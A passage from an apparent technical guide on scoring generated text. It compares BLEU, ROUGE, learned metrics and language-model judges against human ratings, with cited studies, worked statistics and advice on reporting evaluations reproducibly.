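Before scoring anything important, a team should run a small test with known scores, such as the refund replies. With sacreBLEU's defaults and the single original reference, output A should score 50.0 and output B 15.0. If B scores 0, smoothing is off. Adding a capital letter to A should lower its score to 41.1, and adding a full stop instead should lower it to 43.2. The F1 scores for ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L should be 0.933, 0.769 and 0.933 for A, and 0.444, 0.250 and 0.333 for B. The team can use the reply "refunds approved on 3 May" to check whether stemming is on, and the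 two swapped sentences to check whether the software has found the line breaks. These tests take a few seconds to run, and a team can put them in the same file as its real evaluation so that they run again whenever someone updates the package.

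## How well overlap scores and judges track human ratings

Fixing the package and settings can make a BLEU score reproducible, but it doesn't show whether a higher score means a better text. Researchers test this by comparing automatic scores with human ratings of the same texts, and the results differ widely between tasks. BLEU followed human grades almost as well as a language-model judge did on German legal answers, but hardly at all on answers to statistics questions. In translation, overlap metrics agreed with human ratings more than most judges did when comparing two versions of one passage, but the best judges did better than the metrics when comparing whole systems.

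### Agreement per text and per system

Most studies report a correlation, which is 1 when the scores rise and fall exactly with the human ratings and 0 when the two are unrelated. Pearson's r measures how closely the scores and ratings follow a straight line. Kendall's tau uses only the order of the texts. It is the share of pairs of texts that the metric and the people rank the same way, minus the share they rank in opposite ways. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.5 means that they agree on 75% of pairs.

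Researchers can calculate a metric's agreement with human ratings text by text or system by system, and it can be weak for individual texts but strong for systems. Suppose the quality of individual texts has a standard deviation of 1, and a metric's score is the quality plus unrelated noise with a standard deviation of 2. The correlation between score and quality across texts is 1/√5 ≈ 0.45. Suppose also that one system's texts are better than another's by 0.3 on average. With 500 texts from each system, the noise in the difference between the two average scores has a standard deviation of 2 × √2/√500 ≈ 0.13, so the metric picks the better system about 99% of the time.

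Real judges show the same pattern. Larionov and colleagues tested 12 judge set-ups on translations from 2023. The judges' scores for single segments had correlations of 0.31 to 0.59 with human ratings, but the judges picked the better of two systems 90% to 94% of the time. Averaging over texts reduces only the errors that differ from text to text. If a judge is biased towards one system's style, adding more texts won't remove the error, because it recurs on every text.

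### Human raters as the ceiling

People disagree with one another, so even a perfect metric could not reach a correlation of 1 with their average rating. If R₁ is the correlation between two single raters, the reliability of the average of k raters is

Rₖ = k × R₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × R₁)

and the highest correlation that a metric can expect to reach is √Rₖ.

SummEval, a widely used set of 1,600 news summaries, has ratings from three experts and five crowdworkers. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) found that individual experts' coherence ratings correlated with one another at 0.56. The average of the three experts' ratings therefore has a reliability of 0.79, which puts the ceiling on an overlap score's or judge's correlation with that average at 0.89. For relevance, on which the experts agreed less, the ceiling is 0.84. These ceilings may be too high, because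 the experts rated in two rounds and saw one another's first scores before the second. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.41 to 0.71 between the rounds.

A judge's own run-to-run noise lowers the correlation further:

observed correlation = (correlation without noise) × √Rₖ × √φ

Here φ is the judge's reliability over repeated runs, as in the essay audit. With a φ of 0.80, √φ is 0.89, so running a judge only once lowers its correlation with human ratings by about a tenth. ROUGE has no such loss, because φ is 1 for a formula applied to saved texts. The judge's loss is much smaller than the differences between methods in most of the studies below.

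In SummEval, the experts and crowdworkers apparently weren't rating the same thing, as the formula assumes all raters are. Narayanan's largest judge correlated with the experts at between 0.43 and 0.61, depending on which quality they were rating, but with the crowdworkers at only 0.03 to 0.07. Each crowdworker's ratings correlated with the average of the other four at about 0.62, so they weren't guessing. But the experts' average predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the judge did. The system that wrote a summary explained 18% to 34% of the variance in the experts' ratings and about 1% in the crowd's, which is what chance would produce. The crowd's ratings depended more on the article being summarized.

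Both panels were reliable, so checking reliability alone would not have ruled out either one. Yet the same judge would look respectable or useless depending on which panel the researchers had asked.

Repeating a human evaluation can also give a different answer. *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations* (Huidrom and Belz, 2025) examines sets of three comparable human evaluations. Each set contains an original and two reproductions that led to contradictory conclusions about whether the original held up. In every set, several judging methods agreed strongly with one another and with one reproduction, but disagreed strongly with the other. A metric that closely matched one reproduction would therefore have looked poor when compared with the other.

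Huidrom and Belz suggest using judges to check human evaluations that contradict each other, provided the judges agree with one another and clearly support one result. Such agreement is a useful reason to look for a fault in the other evaluation, but it is weaker proof that the fault exists, since judges trained on similar text may make the same mistakes.

### Summaries since G-EVAL

The claim that judges follow human ratings better than ROUGE relies heavily on the 2023 *G-EVAL* results for news summaries, where GPT-4 reached an average rank correlation of about 0.5 with human ratings. Larionov and colleagues reran the *G-EVAL* prompts on SummEval with models available in early 2025. They reported Kendall's tau, which is usually lower than other correlations on the same data, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the 0.5 from *G-EVAL*.

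| Judge | Coherence | Consistency | Relevance | Fluency | Average tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasons first) | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| o3-mini, high effort (reasons first) | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.23 |

Reasoning before the score didn't help on average, but it helped DeepSeek R1 a great deal in judging consistency, meaning whether the summary matches the article. An average over four qualities doesn't show that a judge can be good at rating one and poor at rating another.

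Because SummEval's ratings are public, newer models may have been trained on them. Larionov and colleagues therefore added a second dataset whose human scores are not online. The 12 set-ups agreed more closely with human scores on that dataset, with tau between 0.37 and 0.65, so training on the ratings is unlikely to explain their SummEval results.

Judge size mattered more than reasoning. Narayanan tested six sizes of Qwen2.5 as judges, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Each judge's score was the probability-weighted average of the possible scores from a single pass, so random sampling did not affect it. The average correlation with the experts was 0.13 for the smallest judge and 0.55 for the largest, while a single expert's correlation with the rest of the panel was 0.76.

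### Translation: the 2025 WMT results

WMT, a machine translation conference, runs an annual comparison of automatic metrics. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, 2025) evaluated 48 methods on the output of about 20 translation systems per language pair. For most pairs, annotators marked the errors in each translation and then rated it from 0 to 100.

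The table gives averages over the 14 language pairs that had references. The passage column shows how often the method and the annotator ranked two translations of the same passage in the same order, with credit for agreeing on a tie. The system column measures whether the method's scores separate two systems as confidently as the human ratings do.

| Method | Type | Passages | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|
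| chrF | Overlap of character sequences | 0.554 | 0.789 |
| BLEU | Overlap of words | 0.543 | 0.770 |
| YiSi-1 | Learned, similarity of meaning | 0.558 | 0.791 |
| BERTScore | Learned, similarity of meaning | 0.553 | 0.770 |
| COMET-22 | Learned, trained on human ratings | 0.539 | 0.709 |
| TASER-Ref (uses OpenAI's o3) | Judge with a reference | 0.549 | 0.846 |
| GPT-4.1 | Judge without a reference | 0.489 | 0.849 |
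| Claude 4 | Judge without a reference | 0.352 | 0.833 |
| Sentinel-cand | Control that reads only the translation | 0.494 | 0.572 |

In the passage column, even the best methods scored only about 16 points above guessing. Another control used only the source text, so it gave every translation of a passage the same score and was right only when the annotator also declared a tie. Its score of 0.193 means that about a fifth of the pairs were ties. Guessing without ever declaring a tie would therefore score about 0.40.

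GPT-4.1 did slightly worse at judging individual passages than the control that wasn't given the source text. Claude 4 did worse than guessing, probably because it gave many competing translations the same score. Both still did very well at judging whole systems, where their errors could cancel out across many passages.

The judges were weak on passages partly because they had no reference translation. Adding one to TASER, a method that prompts o3 to assess translations, raised its passage score from 0.499 to 0.549 but its system score only from 0.833 to 0.846. A fair comparison on passages is therefore between chrF and TASER-Ref, the version with a reference. Their scores were almost the same.

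The strength of chrF and BLEU surprised the organizers, because trained metrics had done better in recent years. They had chosen harder source texts, longer passages and a wider range of languages than before, and they say the result needs more analysis. Their selection of inputs may also have helped, because annotators rated only the half on which the systems' translations differed most, as measured by chrF. This gave overlap metrics large differences in wording to measure. The BLEU figure for systems is an average over passages, not the pooled score that papers normally publish.

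On the two language pairs without references, GPT-4.1 still scored 0.725 for systems. BLEU and chrF couldn't take part at all.

A judge that ranks systems well may still be poor at locating errors. According to *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), the best automatic methods in the same WMT comparison scored 9% to 13% on marking the exact characters in error, while human annotators scored 47%.

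### Where learned metrics fit

Learned metrics are a middle option between counting words and prompting a judge. BERTScore uses a trained language model to turn each word into a list of numbers that depends on its context, then matches each word in the output with the most similar word in the reference. This means "pay the money back" can get credit against "refund". COMET-22 converts the source, the translation and the reference into lists of numbers and predicts a human rating from them. It was trained on ratings that WMT collected between 2017 and 2019.

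Anyone can download a fixed copy of these models and run it again years later. They compute a score without choosing tokens, so rounding differences between machines can move it slightly but can't flip a choice between two nearly tied tokens. The WMT results include an accidental test of whether scores can be reproduced. One team entered baseCOMET, apparently the unmodified scores of the model that the organizers ran as COMET-22, and both versions averaged 0.539 on passages and 0.709 on systems.

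Reproducing a COMET score requires knowing which model and software version produced it. Lavie and colleagues report using the model `wmt22-comet-da` with version 2.0.2 of the COMET software. CometKiwi, from the same family, doesn't use a reference translation and scored only 0.526 at the system level. Its scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better, while scores from Google's MetricX run from 0 to 25, and lower is better. BERTScore returns precision, recall and F1, and can give rare words extra weight, so its users face some of the same reporting problems as ROUGE users.

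Developers can also optimize for a metric with frozen weights by generating several translations and keeping whichever one scores highest, which raises the score more than the quality. The organizers of the translation contest warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) that their metric-based ranking might favour systems that do this. Lavie and colleagues repeated their analysis on a selection of translation systems to limit the effect. COMET-22's system score rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while BLEU's barely changed, at 0.769. COMET-22's whole deficit against BLEU on systems therefore came from the translations that the organizers had left out.

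For *In the Blind*, Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026) used three learned metrics that need no reference to choose the best of up to 26 candidate translations. Language-identification software flagged 154 of the 3,277 documents picked by their first selector as being in the wrong language, though nine of those were false alarms. Of 198 documents meant to be in Kazakh, 51 were in Russian. The Russian text was fluent, and the metrics scored it above correct Kazakh. BLEU would have scored it near zero against a Kazakh reference.

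The same study also tested the metrics on translations that were already good, using the 1,409 paragraphs that human raters scored highest in the 2025 data, with an average of 94 out of 100. Within this set, MetricX correlated with the human ratings at 0.50, xCOMET at 0.17 and CometKiwi at 0.07. Across all the researchers' own candidate translations, good and bad, the three metrics correlated with one another at 0.79 to 0.87, mainly because all of them scored usable translations above broken ones.

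### Legal answers and statistics answers

Two studies seem to contradict each other about BLEU. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) collected three answers to each of 15 exam-style cases in German law: one from a person working without AI, one from a person using AI and one from a model alone. Three graders who didn't know the source marked each of the 45 answers out of 100. In *Can LLM Reasoning Be Trusted?* (Nagarkar, Bogachev and Sharoff, 2026), people marked models' answers to 50 statistics questions for correctness, explanation and reasoning.

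The legal study reports Pearson's r and the statistics study reports Kendall's tau. If both sets of scores roughly follow a bell curve, r = sin(π × tau/2) converts tau to the same scale as r.

| Method | Legal answers, r | Statistics answers, tau | Statistics answers, approximate r |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.70 | 0.098 | 0.15 |
| ROUGE | 0.68 | not tested | |
| METEOR (another overlap metric) | 0.72 | not tested | |
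| BERTScore | not reported against human grades | 0.022 | 0.03 |
| Sentence-embedding similarity | 0.32 | 0.082 | 0.13 |
| Judges | 0.76 | 0.298 to 0.536 | 0.45 to 0.75 |

The judges did about as well in both studies, except for the weakest judge on statistics, while BLEU fell from 0.70 to about 0.15. Access to a reference answer doesn't explain the difference, because the judges had one in their prompts in both studies and BLEU also uses one.

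With only 45 legal answers, the lead of the judge, GPT-5.4 mini, over BLEU is too small to mean much. If the answers were independent, the 95% interval for the correlation with human ratings would run from about 0.51 to 0.82 for BLEU and from 0.60 to 0.86 for the judge. The graders' lowest and highest marks for a typical answer were 23.9 points apart. Their averages had a reliability of 0.84, so no automatic score could be expected to correlate with them above about 0.92.

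#### Freedom of wording

Differences in wording most likely explain why BLEU's agreement with human ratings drops so sharply on statistics. German law students learn to write in a fixed pattern, in which they name the rule, define its terms, apply it to the facts and state the result. Two good answers therefore cite the same statutes and share many stock phrases. In statistics, one question asked for the probability of drawing exactly two white balls in four draws. The reference gave 0.375 and the model gave 3/8, which is correct, but the two numbers have no words in common for BLEU to match.

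In the second example that Nagarkar and colleagues discuss, a judge scored a wrong answer too highly. A gambler starts with 50 dollars and bets one dollar at a time on fair coin tosses, and the problem is to find the chance of reaching 200 dollars before going broke. The correct answer is 0.25, but the model answered 0.0519, using a method that doesn't fit the problem. The judge called the solution mostly correct and gave it 3.5 out of 5 for correctness. The same judge had given the correct 3/8 answer only 4.5.

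#### Quality of the references

Experts wrote full solutions for the legal cases. The grades and the overlap scores were both based on these solutions, so Nagl and colleagues note that some correlation was to be expected. At least one of the statistics references is closer to a marking guide. Part of it tells the reader to explain why the hypotheses matter for product quality but doesn't give the explanation, so an excellent answer could share little text with it.

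Reference quality is also becoming a bigger issue in translation. WMT (2026) said that references for its 2026 metrics task would come from people editing machine translations, or from automatic generation and selection. A reference edited from one system's output will probably share more wording with that output than with other systems' translations, so an overlap metric would favor that system. Kanojia and colleagues built such references automatically. Human raters scored the references level with the strongest translation systems when the selector had kept a leading model's candidate, and up to 17 points lower on a 100-point scale when it hadn't.

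#### Length

Length explains some of BLEU's agreement with human grades on the legal cases. Llama 4 wrote an average of 691 words per case and got the lowest average score from the judge, 37.8 points. GPT-5.4 wrote 2,190 words and got 66.6. A short answer can't cover much of a long reference and tends to leave out legal points, so it tends to get both a low overlap score and a low grade. When Nagl and colleagues controlled for length, the link between overlap and human grades weakened but remained.

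The averages are much less informative for the same benchmark's 531 short questions, which have answers of about 50 to 170 words. Llama 4 had the highest ROUGE and BLEU of the 12 systems, but the judge ranked it ninth. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest ROUGE but the third-highest accuracy on the yes/no decision in each question. It also wrote the longest answers, which probably lowered its ROUGE.

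#### Range of quality

Any metric looks better when the texts range from terrible to excellent. Suppose a metric's score is quality plus unrelated noise, and a team narrows its test set so that the standard deviation of quality falls to a fraction u of what it was. A correlation of r then becomes

r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

If the spread in answer quality were halved, BLEU's correlation with human ratings on legal answers would fall from 0.70 to 0.44, and the judge's from 0.76 to 0.50. A team comparing two strong systems should expect correlations closer to these lower figures than to the published ones, which came from answers by a mixture of strong models, weak models and students.

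This effect probably doesn't explain the gap between the two studies. The statistics systems' average human marks ranged from 3.1 to 4.4 out of 5, about a quarter of the scale, while the judge's averages for the legal systems covered about a third. That difference is too small to reduce a correlation from 0.70 to 0.15.

### A steady judge that is steadily wrong

In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had nine people and two small language-model judges score the same 300 answers from 0 to 100. The answers came from a very small model, a version of GPT-2, and covered facts, instructions, mathematics, reasoning and writing. Each judge scored every answer three times with the same instructions.

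| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score on all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the average human rating | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average distance from the human rating | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average excess over the human rating | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

The more repeatable judge was less accurate on every measure. Human disagreement can't explain the low correlations, because the nine raters' scores had an average pairwise correlation of 0.967, far higher than among the legal graders or the SummEval experts.

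Subtracting 23 points from every Llama score would match the human average but leave the answers in the wrong order. The judge's correlation with human ratings was 0.59 on factual questions but only 0.03 on mathematics, where its scores carried almost no information about which answers people preferred. A team that had checked this judge only on factual questions would have missed its poor performance on mathematics.

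These judges are small and old, and the answers were far worse than what current chatbots write, so the figures are weak evidence of how the leading models would do. They do show that a judge can have a 97% repeat rate and still correlate with human ratings at only 0.275. A second judge would also have been a poor check, because the two judges' scores correlated with each other at 0.531, well above either judge's correlation with the human ratings.

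## Choosing a scoring method and reporting it

No scoring method suits every task. BLEU, for example, gave good results on legal answers but poor ones on statistics answers. The choice depends on the output, what the team wants to know, and who has to be able to check the result.

### Five questions, in order

1. Can a program check the answer exactly? If so, the team needs neither a judge nor an overlap metric. A program can compare a label with the correct one, run generated code against its tests, or look up the refund date in a structured reply. It should accept equivalent forms, such as 3/8 for 0.375. The team should write those rules before it sees any outputs, or it may bend them to excuse its own system's mistakes. If a program can check only part of an output, such as the date and the amount, another method can score the rest, and the two results should stay separate.

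2. Is there a trusted reference, and how many wordings would be right? Without a reference, overlap metrics can't run at all. With one, a quick test is to have two people write the answer separately and score one against the other. The two refund references, "the refund was approved on 3 May" and "on 3 May the company agreed to refund the money", have a ROUGE-1 of 0.59 with each other, while the false output A gets 0.93 against the first. When two correct answers overlap less than a correct answer and a wrong one, the team should use a judge and put the reference in its prompt.

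3. Is the question "did the output change?" or "is it good?" An overlap metric can answer the first by comparing the new output with the previous one, which doesn't even need a reference. The second needs a judge or human readers, unless nearly every correct answer has the same wording.

4. Must an outsider be able to recompute the number years later? Hosted judges are a poor choice if so. In *Same Prompt, Different Answer*, which covers 4,104 experiments with temperature zero and fixed seeds, hosted models reproduced their own output 22.1% of the time and locally run models 95.6%. Those figures concern the outputs themselves, and two different explanations can still end in the same score. But a local model also can't disappear, provided the team keeps a copy.

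5. Can the team send the text to an outside model? If not, it can still use overlap metrics, learned metrics or an open-weight judge on its own machines.

The answers to the last two questions limit which judge a team can use, but they don't make ROUGE a good measure of quality. A hospital that wants to know whether its discharge summaries are accurate, but can't send them to an outside service, should run a judge model on its own systems and have clinicians check a sample.

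### Where overlap metrics are the better choice

Overlap works best when the output should match the reference almost word for word, as in speech recognition. The standard measure there, word error rate, counts the wrong, extra and missing words in a transcript and divides by the length of the reference. If a customer said "the refund was approved on 3 May" and the software transcribed output A, which has one error, the rate would be 1/7, or 14%. Counting these differences suits speech recognition because any departure from the speaker's words is an error. The German legal answers, with their stock phrases, were a looser example of output that should match its reference.

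Regression tests, which check that a change to a system hasn't broken it, are another good use for ROUGE. In 2023, MLPerf Inference, an industry benchmark of how fast computers run AI models, added a test in which the model GPT-J summarizes news articles. Companies may speed the model up, for example by storing its numbers with fewer digits, but their version must reach at least 99% of the original's ROUGE scores. This rule works even if ROUGE is a mediocre measure of summary quality, as long as a damaged model's scores fall.

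A team that wants to compare its system with older published results often has to use ROUGE or BLEU, because papers from before 2023 rarely report a judge's score. The team should use the older paper's scoring package, as *CiteBench* did. Rescoring the older system's saved outputs is better. If the team has neither the outputs nor the original scoring settings, a difference of a point or two isn't worth interpreting.

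Outside auditors benefit from a method they can run themselves. Post could compare tokenizers only because he could rescore saved translations. Lucas and colleagues designed their tool partly for compliance officers, who may not know how to program. They note that the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document their evaluation metrics and results. If that documentation includes a ROUGE score, an auditor can recompute it from the saved texts without an account at any AI company.

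The same tool runs BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore entirely on the user's own server, but its judge metrics send the text to outside companies. Article 28 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company that sends personal data to another firm for processing to have a formal agreement with that firm. For the support chatbot, this requirement would apply to any reply containing a customer's name or bank details.

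Overlap is also the right measure for finding copied wording. Self-Instruct, a 2022 method in which a language model writes its own training tasks, discards a new task if its ROUGE-L with any earlier task is 0.7 or higher. "Write a poem about the sea" and "write a short poem about the sea" have a ROUGE-L of 0.92, so the method would keep only one. "Compose some verses on the ocean" scores 0.17 against the first and would be kept, because the filter misses tasks that repeat an idea in different words. Self-Instruct produced about 52,000 tasks, and comparing each with every earlier one takes more than a billion comparisons. At $0.27 per 1,000 judgments, the lowest price Frohn found for a judge, using a judge for those comparisons would cost over $270,000.

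### Where they should not decide

Overlap metrics such as ROUGE and BLEU are a poor way to pick a winner when good answers can be worded in many ways. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)* makes this point about long summaries and conversations, where scores based on shared word sequences or a single reference now separate good answers from bad ones less well than they used to.

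The team also shouldn't use ROUGE or BLEU to decide anything that depends on a fact or a negation, as the scores of the false refund replies showed. If accuracy matters, the team needs exact checks on names and numbers, a judge that has the source text, or a human reader.

If a team has no reference text and uses a strong language model to write one, BLEU scores would probably favour systems from the same family as that model.

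Strong systems with close scores are the hardest to compare. The interval in the sacreBLEU example is ±0.6 BLEU points, so a lead of 0.3 could easily be luck. A larger test set would shrink the interval but might only show which system's style is closer to the reference writer's. Once systems write better than the reference writers, every improvement on the reference lowers the overlap score.

### Is a repeatable but invalid number worse than a noisy valid one?

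The main objection to repeatable scores is that they may not measure what they are meant to measure, as the title of *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026) implies. That study used an open-weight model to annotate public consultation data. A biased score can do more damage than a noisy one, because averaging reduces noise but not bias.

Suppose system Y is better than system X by 0.2 points, and a judge's scores contain random errors with a standard deviation of 1 per text. With 400 texts from each system, the difference between their averages has a standard deviation of about 1 × √2/√400 ≈ 0.07, so Y gets the higher average more than 99% of the time. Now suppose ROUGE, converted to the same scale, always scores Y 0.3 points too low because Y rewords more. Y then comes out 0.1 points behind. Rerunning ROUGE gives the same wrong result, and adding texts only makes it look more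 certain.

ROUGE's bias against rewording matters only if it differs between the things being compared. When a team compares yesterday's Y with today's Y and both reword equally, ROUGE lowers both scores by 0.3 and the difference between them is still correct. The objection therefore holds when a team uses ROUGE to choose between two different systems, but mostly fails when the team uses it to monitor one system for changes. It would hold there too if a change made Y reword more.

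A second reply is that when a score is repeatable, other people can find out what is wrong with it. Grusky could trace incorrect ROUGE scores to particular packages because the formula is public and the packages still run. If a hosted judge had a similar fault and its provider then retired it, nobody could show what went wrong.

The objection also applies to judges. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) examined popular benchmarks that rely on judges and found that many judges didn't follow the scoring scheme in their instructions. Ranking formulas then turned the verdicts into orderly leaderboards that hid the problem. The paper proposes, among other checks, testing whether a judge's overall verdict follows from its own scores on the separate criteria. A judge can fail this test even if it gives the same verdict on every run.

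A noisy method can still be repeatable if small differences between runs are allowed. *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history* (2026) proposes a standard called ε-reproducibility, under which the results of two runs of the same process may differ by no more than a small amount ε. By that standard, a judge whose average score moves by 0.02 between runs is repeatable enough for a team that cares about differences of 0.2.

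### A worked evaluation: two summarizers and 400 articles

A news publisher uses summarizer X and is considering Y, which its developers are still adjusting. The publisher has 400 articles, each with a summary by one of its editors. The figures in this example are invented.

#### ROUGE as an alarm

After each change to Y's prompt or code, the developers regenerate the 400 summaries and compute two ROUGE-2 scores, one against the editors' summaries and one against Y's last approved summaries. The second score directly measures how much the summaries have changed.

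Y is a language model, so its wording varies even when nobody has changed anything. To set the alarm threshold, the developers first generate the 400 summaries five times without any change. If the average ROUGE-2 against the editors' summaries has a standard deviation of 0.002 across the five batches, they can set the alarm to go off when the average moves by three times that, or 0.006. It should go off for a rise as well as a fall, since a rise may mean that Y has started copying whole sentences from the articles. They set a threshold for the second figure in the same way.

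When the alarm goes off, someone reads the 20 summaries that changed most. The alarm doesn't determine whether a change is accepted. Adding "not" to a 60-word summary can reverse a claim, but its ROUGE-1 score against the earlier version is still 0.99, so the developers also run a short program that lists every summary in which a number or a negation has changed.

A cheap judge could do this job instead. Google's Chrome for Developers, in *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)*, suggests a fast, inexpensive model for daily checks and a more powerful one for the final tests before release. The cheap judge might notice the "not", but its daily scores would vary between runs, even on the same text.

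#### A pinned judge for the decision

Once Y is finished, the publisher generates one summary per article with each system and saves all 800. Its judge is an open-weight model that it has downloaded, so the version can't change. The judge answers four yes/no questions about each summary, one per call:

- Does the article support every statement?
- Do the names, dates and figures match the article?
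- Does the summary include the main event?
- Can someone who hasn't read the article understand it?

A summary passes if all four answers are yes. In a pilot, the publisher runs the judge ten times on 100 summaries to see how much the verdicts vary. *Large language models for post-publication peer review* (2026) reports a similar pilot, with ten runs on 100 samples for each of two tasks. Majority voting beat a single run in only 6 of 32 set-ups on one task and 8 of 32 on the other, so the main study used single runs. The publisher finds a few borderline summaries in its own pilot, so it settles on three runs with different seeds and a majority vote on each question, for a total of 9,600 calls.

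Before looking at the results, the publisher writes down that it will switch to Y only if the whole 95% interval for the difference in pass rates is above zero and the editors' own ratings also favor Y.

X passes on 336 articles (84%) and Y on 360 (90%). Y passes where X fails on 40 articles, and X passes where Y fails on 16. Only those 56 articles separate the systems, and the standard error of the difference is

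√(56 − 24²/400) / 400 = 0.018

where 24 is 40 minus 16. Y's lead is therefore 6 points, with an interval from 2.4 to 9.6. In the three separate runs, the lead was 5.5, 6.25 and 6.0 points, so the judge's random variation is small beside the uncertainty from the choice of articles.

#### Auditing the judge

*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes guidance on auditing judges that Google published in October 2026. The guidance has three parts. The first is internal stability, which a team tests by scoring the same output several times. Google takes large swings in the scores as a sign that the scoring instructions are too ambiguous. The second is agreement with human experts, corrected for chance. The third is to use several evaluators, by giving each criterion its own prompt and running at least two different models on the same output. The publisher's pilot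 covers the first part, and its one-question calls cover the separate prompts in the third.

The order of the checks matters too. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) interprets a judge's agreement with people only after establishing that the judge behaves consistently.

For the second part, the publisher picks 100 articles at random, and two editors rate both systems' summaries without knowing which system wrote which. They settle disagreements by discussion.

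| | Judge passed it | Judge failed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editors found it good | 162 | 8 | 170 |
| Editors found it faulty | 12 | 18 | 30 |

The judge and the editors agree on 180 of the 200 summaries, or 90%. But a judge that passed every summary would agree with the editors on 85%, and kappa is only 0.59. The judge passes 95% of the good summaries but catches only 60% of the faulty ones.

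That weakness is common. In *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, AICET, a centre at the National University of Singapore, reports that judges passed more than 96% of correct outputs but caught fewer than 25% of wrong ones. AICET estimated each judge's bias from five human-labelled datasets and corrected for it, which reduced the largest error to 1.2%. The best panel of 14 models without that correction had about twice the error.

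The simplest version of such a correction takes one line:

true pass rate = (judge's pass rate + catch rate − 1) / (pass rate on good texts + catch rate − 1)

For X this gives (0.84 + 0.60 − 1)/(0.953 + 0.60 − 1), or about 80%, and for Y about 90%. Y's lead grows from 6 points to 11, because a judge that misses errors makes both systems look better and more alike. With AICET's figures of 96% and 25%, a true lead of 10 points would appear as about 2 points.

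The formula assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on both systems. If Y's errors are harder to spot, the correction overstates Y's lead. In the sample, the judge caught 13 of X's 20 faulty summaries and 5 of Y's 10, but these numbers are too small to show whether Y's errors are harder to spot. The editors' ratings don't depend on the formula's assumption. Y leads by 10 points in those ratings, with an interval from about 1 to 19, so both of the publisher's conditions hold.

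Most summaries are good, so the sample contains few faulty ones. The publisher can also plant serious errors, such as a changed date or an extra "not", in 50 good summaries and count how many the judge catches. It should not use this count in the correction, because planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones.

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) describes how MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, used a test set of this kind when it changed how its judges flag unsafe or unhelpful messages. Before the change, only 0.6% of flags were real problems. The company began to flag a message only if every run in a panel failed it, chose a judge model for each check and softened the instructions. The share of real problems rose to 49%, so analysts now read about two flags to find one problem instead of about 170. A unanimous rule can easily miss real failures, though.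 If a judge catches a failure in 90% of its runs, three runs all catch it only 73% of the time. Russell therefore tested the new set-up on a collection of severe failures, and all 21 of the company's evaluators still caught every one.

The third part of Google's guidance is to use a second model. The publisher should choose one from a different company, because a second judge that makes the same mistakes as the first adds little. Podkopaev (2026, *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*) recommends discounting judges whose outputs are highly correlated. If three judges' errors have a correlation of 0.6, averaging their scores reduces the error only about as much as 1.4 independent judges would.

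#### When ROUGE and the judge disagree

Suppose system X has a higher ROUGE-2 score than system Y against the editors' summaries, 0.21 to 0.18, but the judge rates Y higher. The publisher shouldn't average the two results, because they measure different things. It should find the 30 articles on which ROUGE-2 and the judge disagree most and have an editor read both summaries of each without knowing which system wrote which.

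A few articles are often enough to show the cause. X may copy opening sentences that the editors also reused, while Y rewords them, so the ROUGE gap reflects style. The software may have lost the line breaks in Y's summaries, or Y's summaries may be longer, which lowers ROUGE and can raise a judge's score. If the editor prefers X's summaries for most of the 30 articles, the publisher should stop trusting the judge's lead and have editors rate more of the random sample before deciding. The publisher can't use the 30 articles to re-estimate the lead, because it picked them for being unusual.

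Disagreements during development need a different response, because there the question is what changed.

| ROUGE against the last approved summaries | Judge's pass rate | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large change | Steady | Y reworded its summaries | Read a few, then approve the new ones |
| Little change | Moves | The judge or its server changed, or small edits altered facts | Rescore the old saved summaries to see whether the judge has changed |
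| Large change | Moves | Y really changed | Have an editor confirm the direction |
| Little change | Steady | Probably nothing | Check the list of changed numbers and negations |

### What to report

In July 2026, Coqueret and colleagues proposed a reporting standard for articles and their replication packages, along with guidance for journals' data editors. They warn that even an open-weight model is reproducible only with its complete hardware and software, so a report that names only the model leaves out part of the method.

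Vilhuber had earlier treated the problem as one of preservation. In his 2024 talk *Reproducibility in an AI World*, he compared AI systems with commercial software and outside services whose workings researchers can't inspect. His chapter *Curation and Reproducibility in an Artificial Intelligence World* adds that other people must be able to get the research materials in the future, within a reasonable time. A link to a company's website doesn't meet that requirement. The chapter says the usual solution is a trusted repository.

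Several recent papers show that this is practical. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) lets readers regenerate its scores, statistics and tables offline, without calling a model. Its appendix lists the exact name, reasoning settings and query dates for every model, including the one that did the grading. *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) comes with a 19.9-megabyte file of every model response. Readers can recompute its numbers from that file for free, while repeating the experiment would cost about $139.

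Other fields have their own reporting standards. *A reporting checklist for large language models* (2026) is a consensus checklist for behavioural science, and *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) has eight guidelines for designing and reporting studies. For systems that search documents or use tools before they answer, *ReproEvalCard* (Pattnayak and Bhatia, 2026) adds a snapshot of the documents and a record of the intermediate steps to the items to report.

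For BLEU or ROUGE, a report should include:

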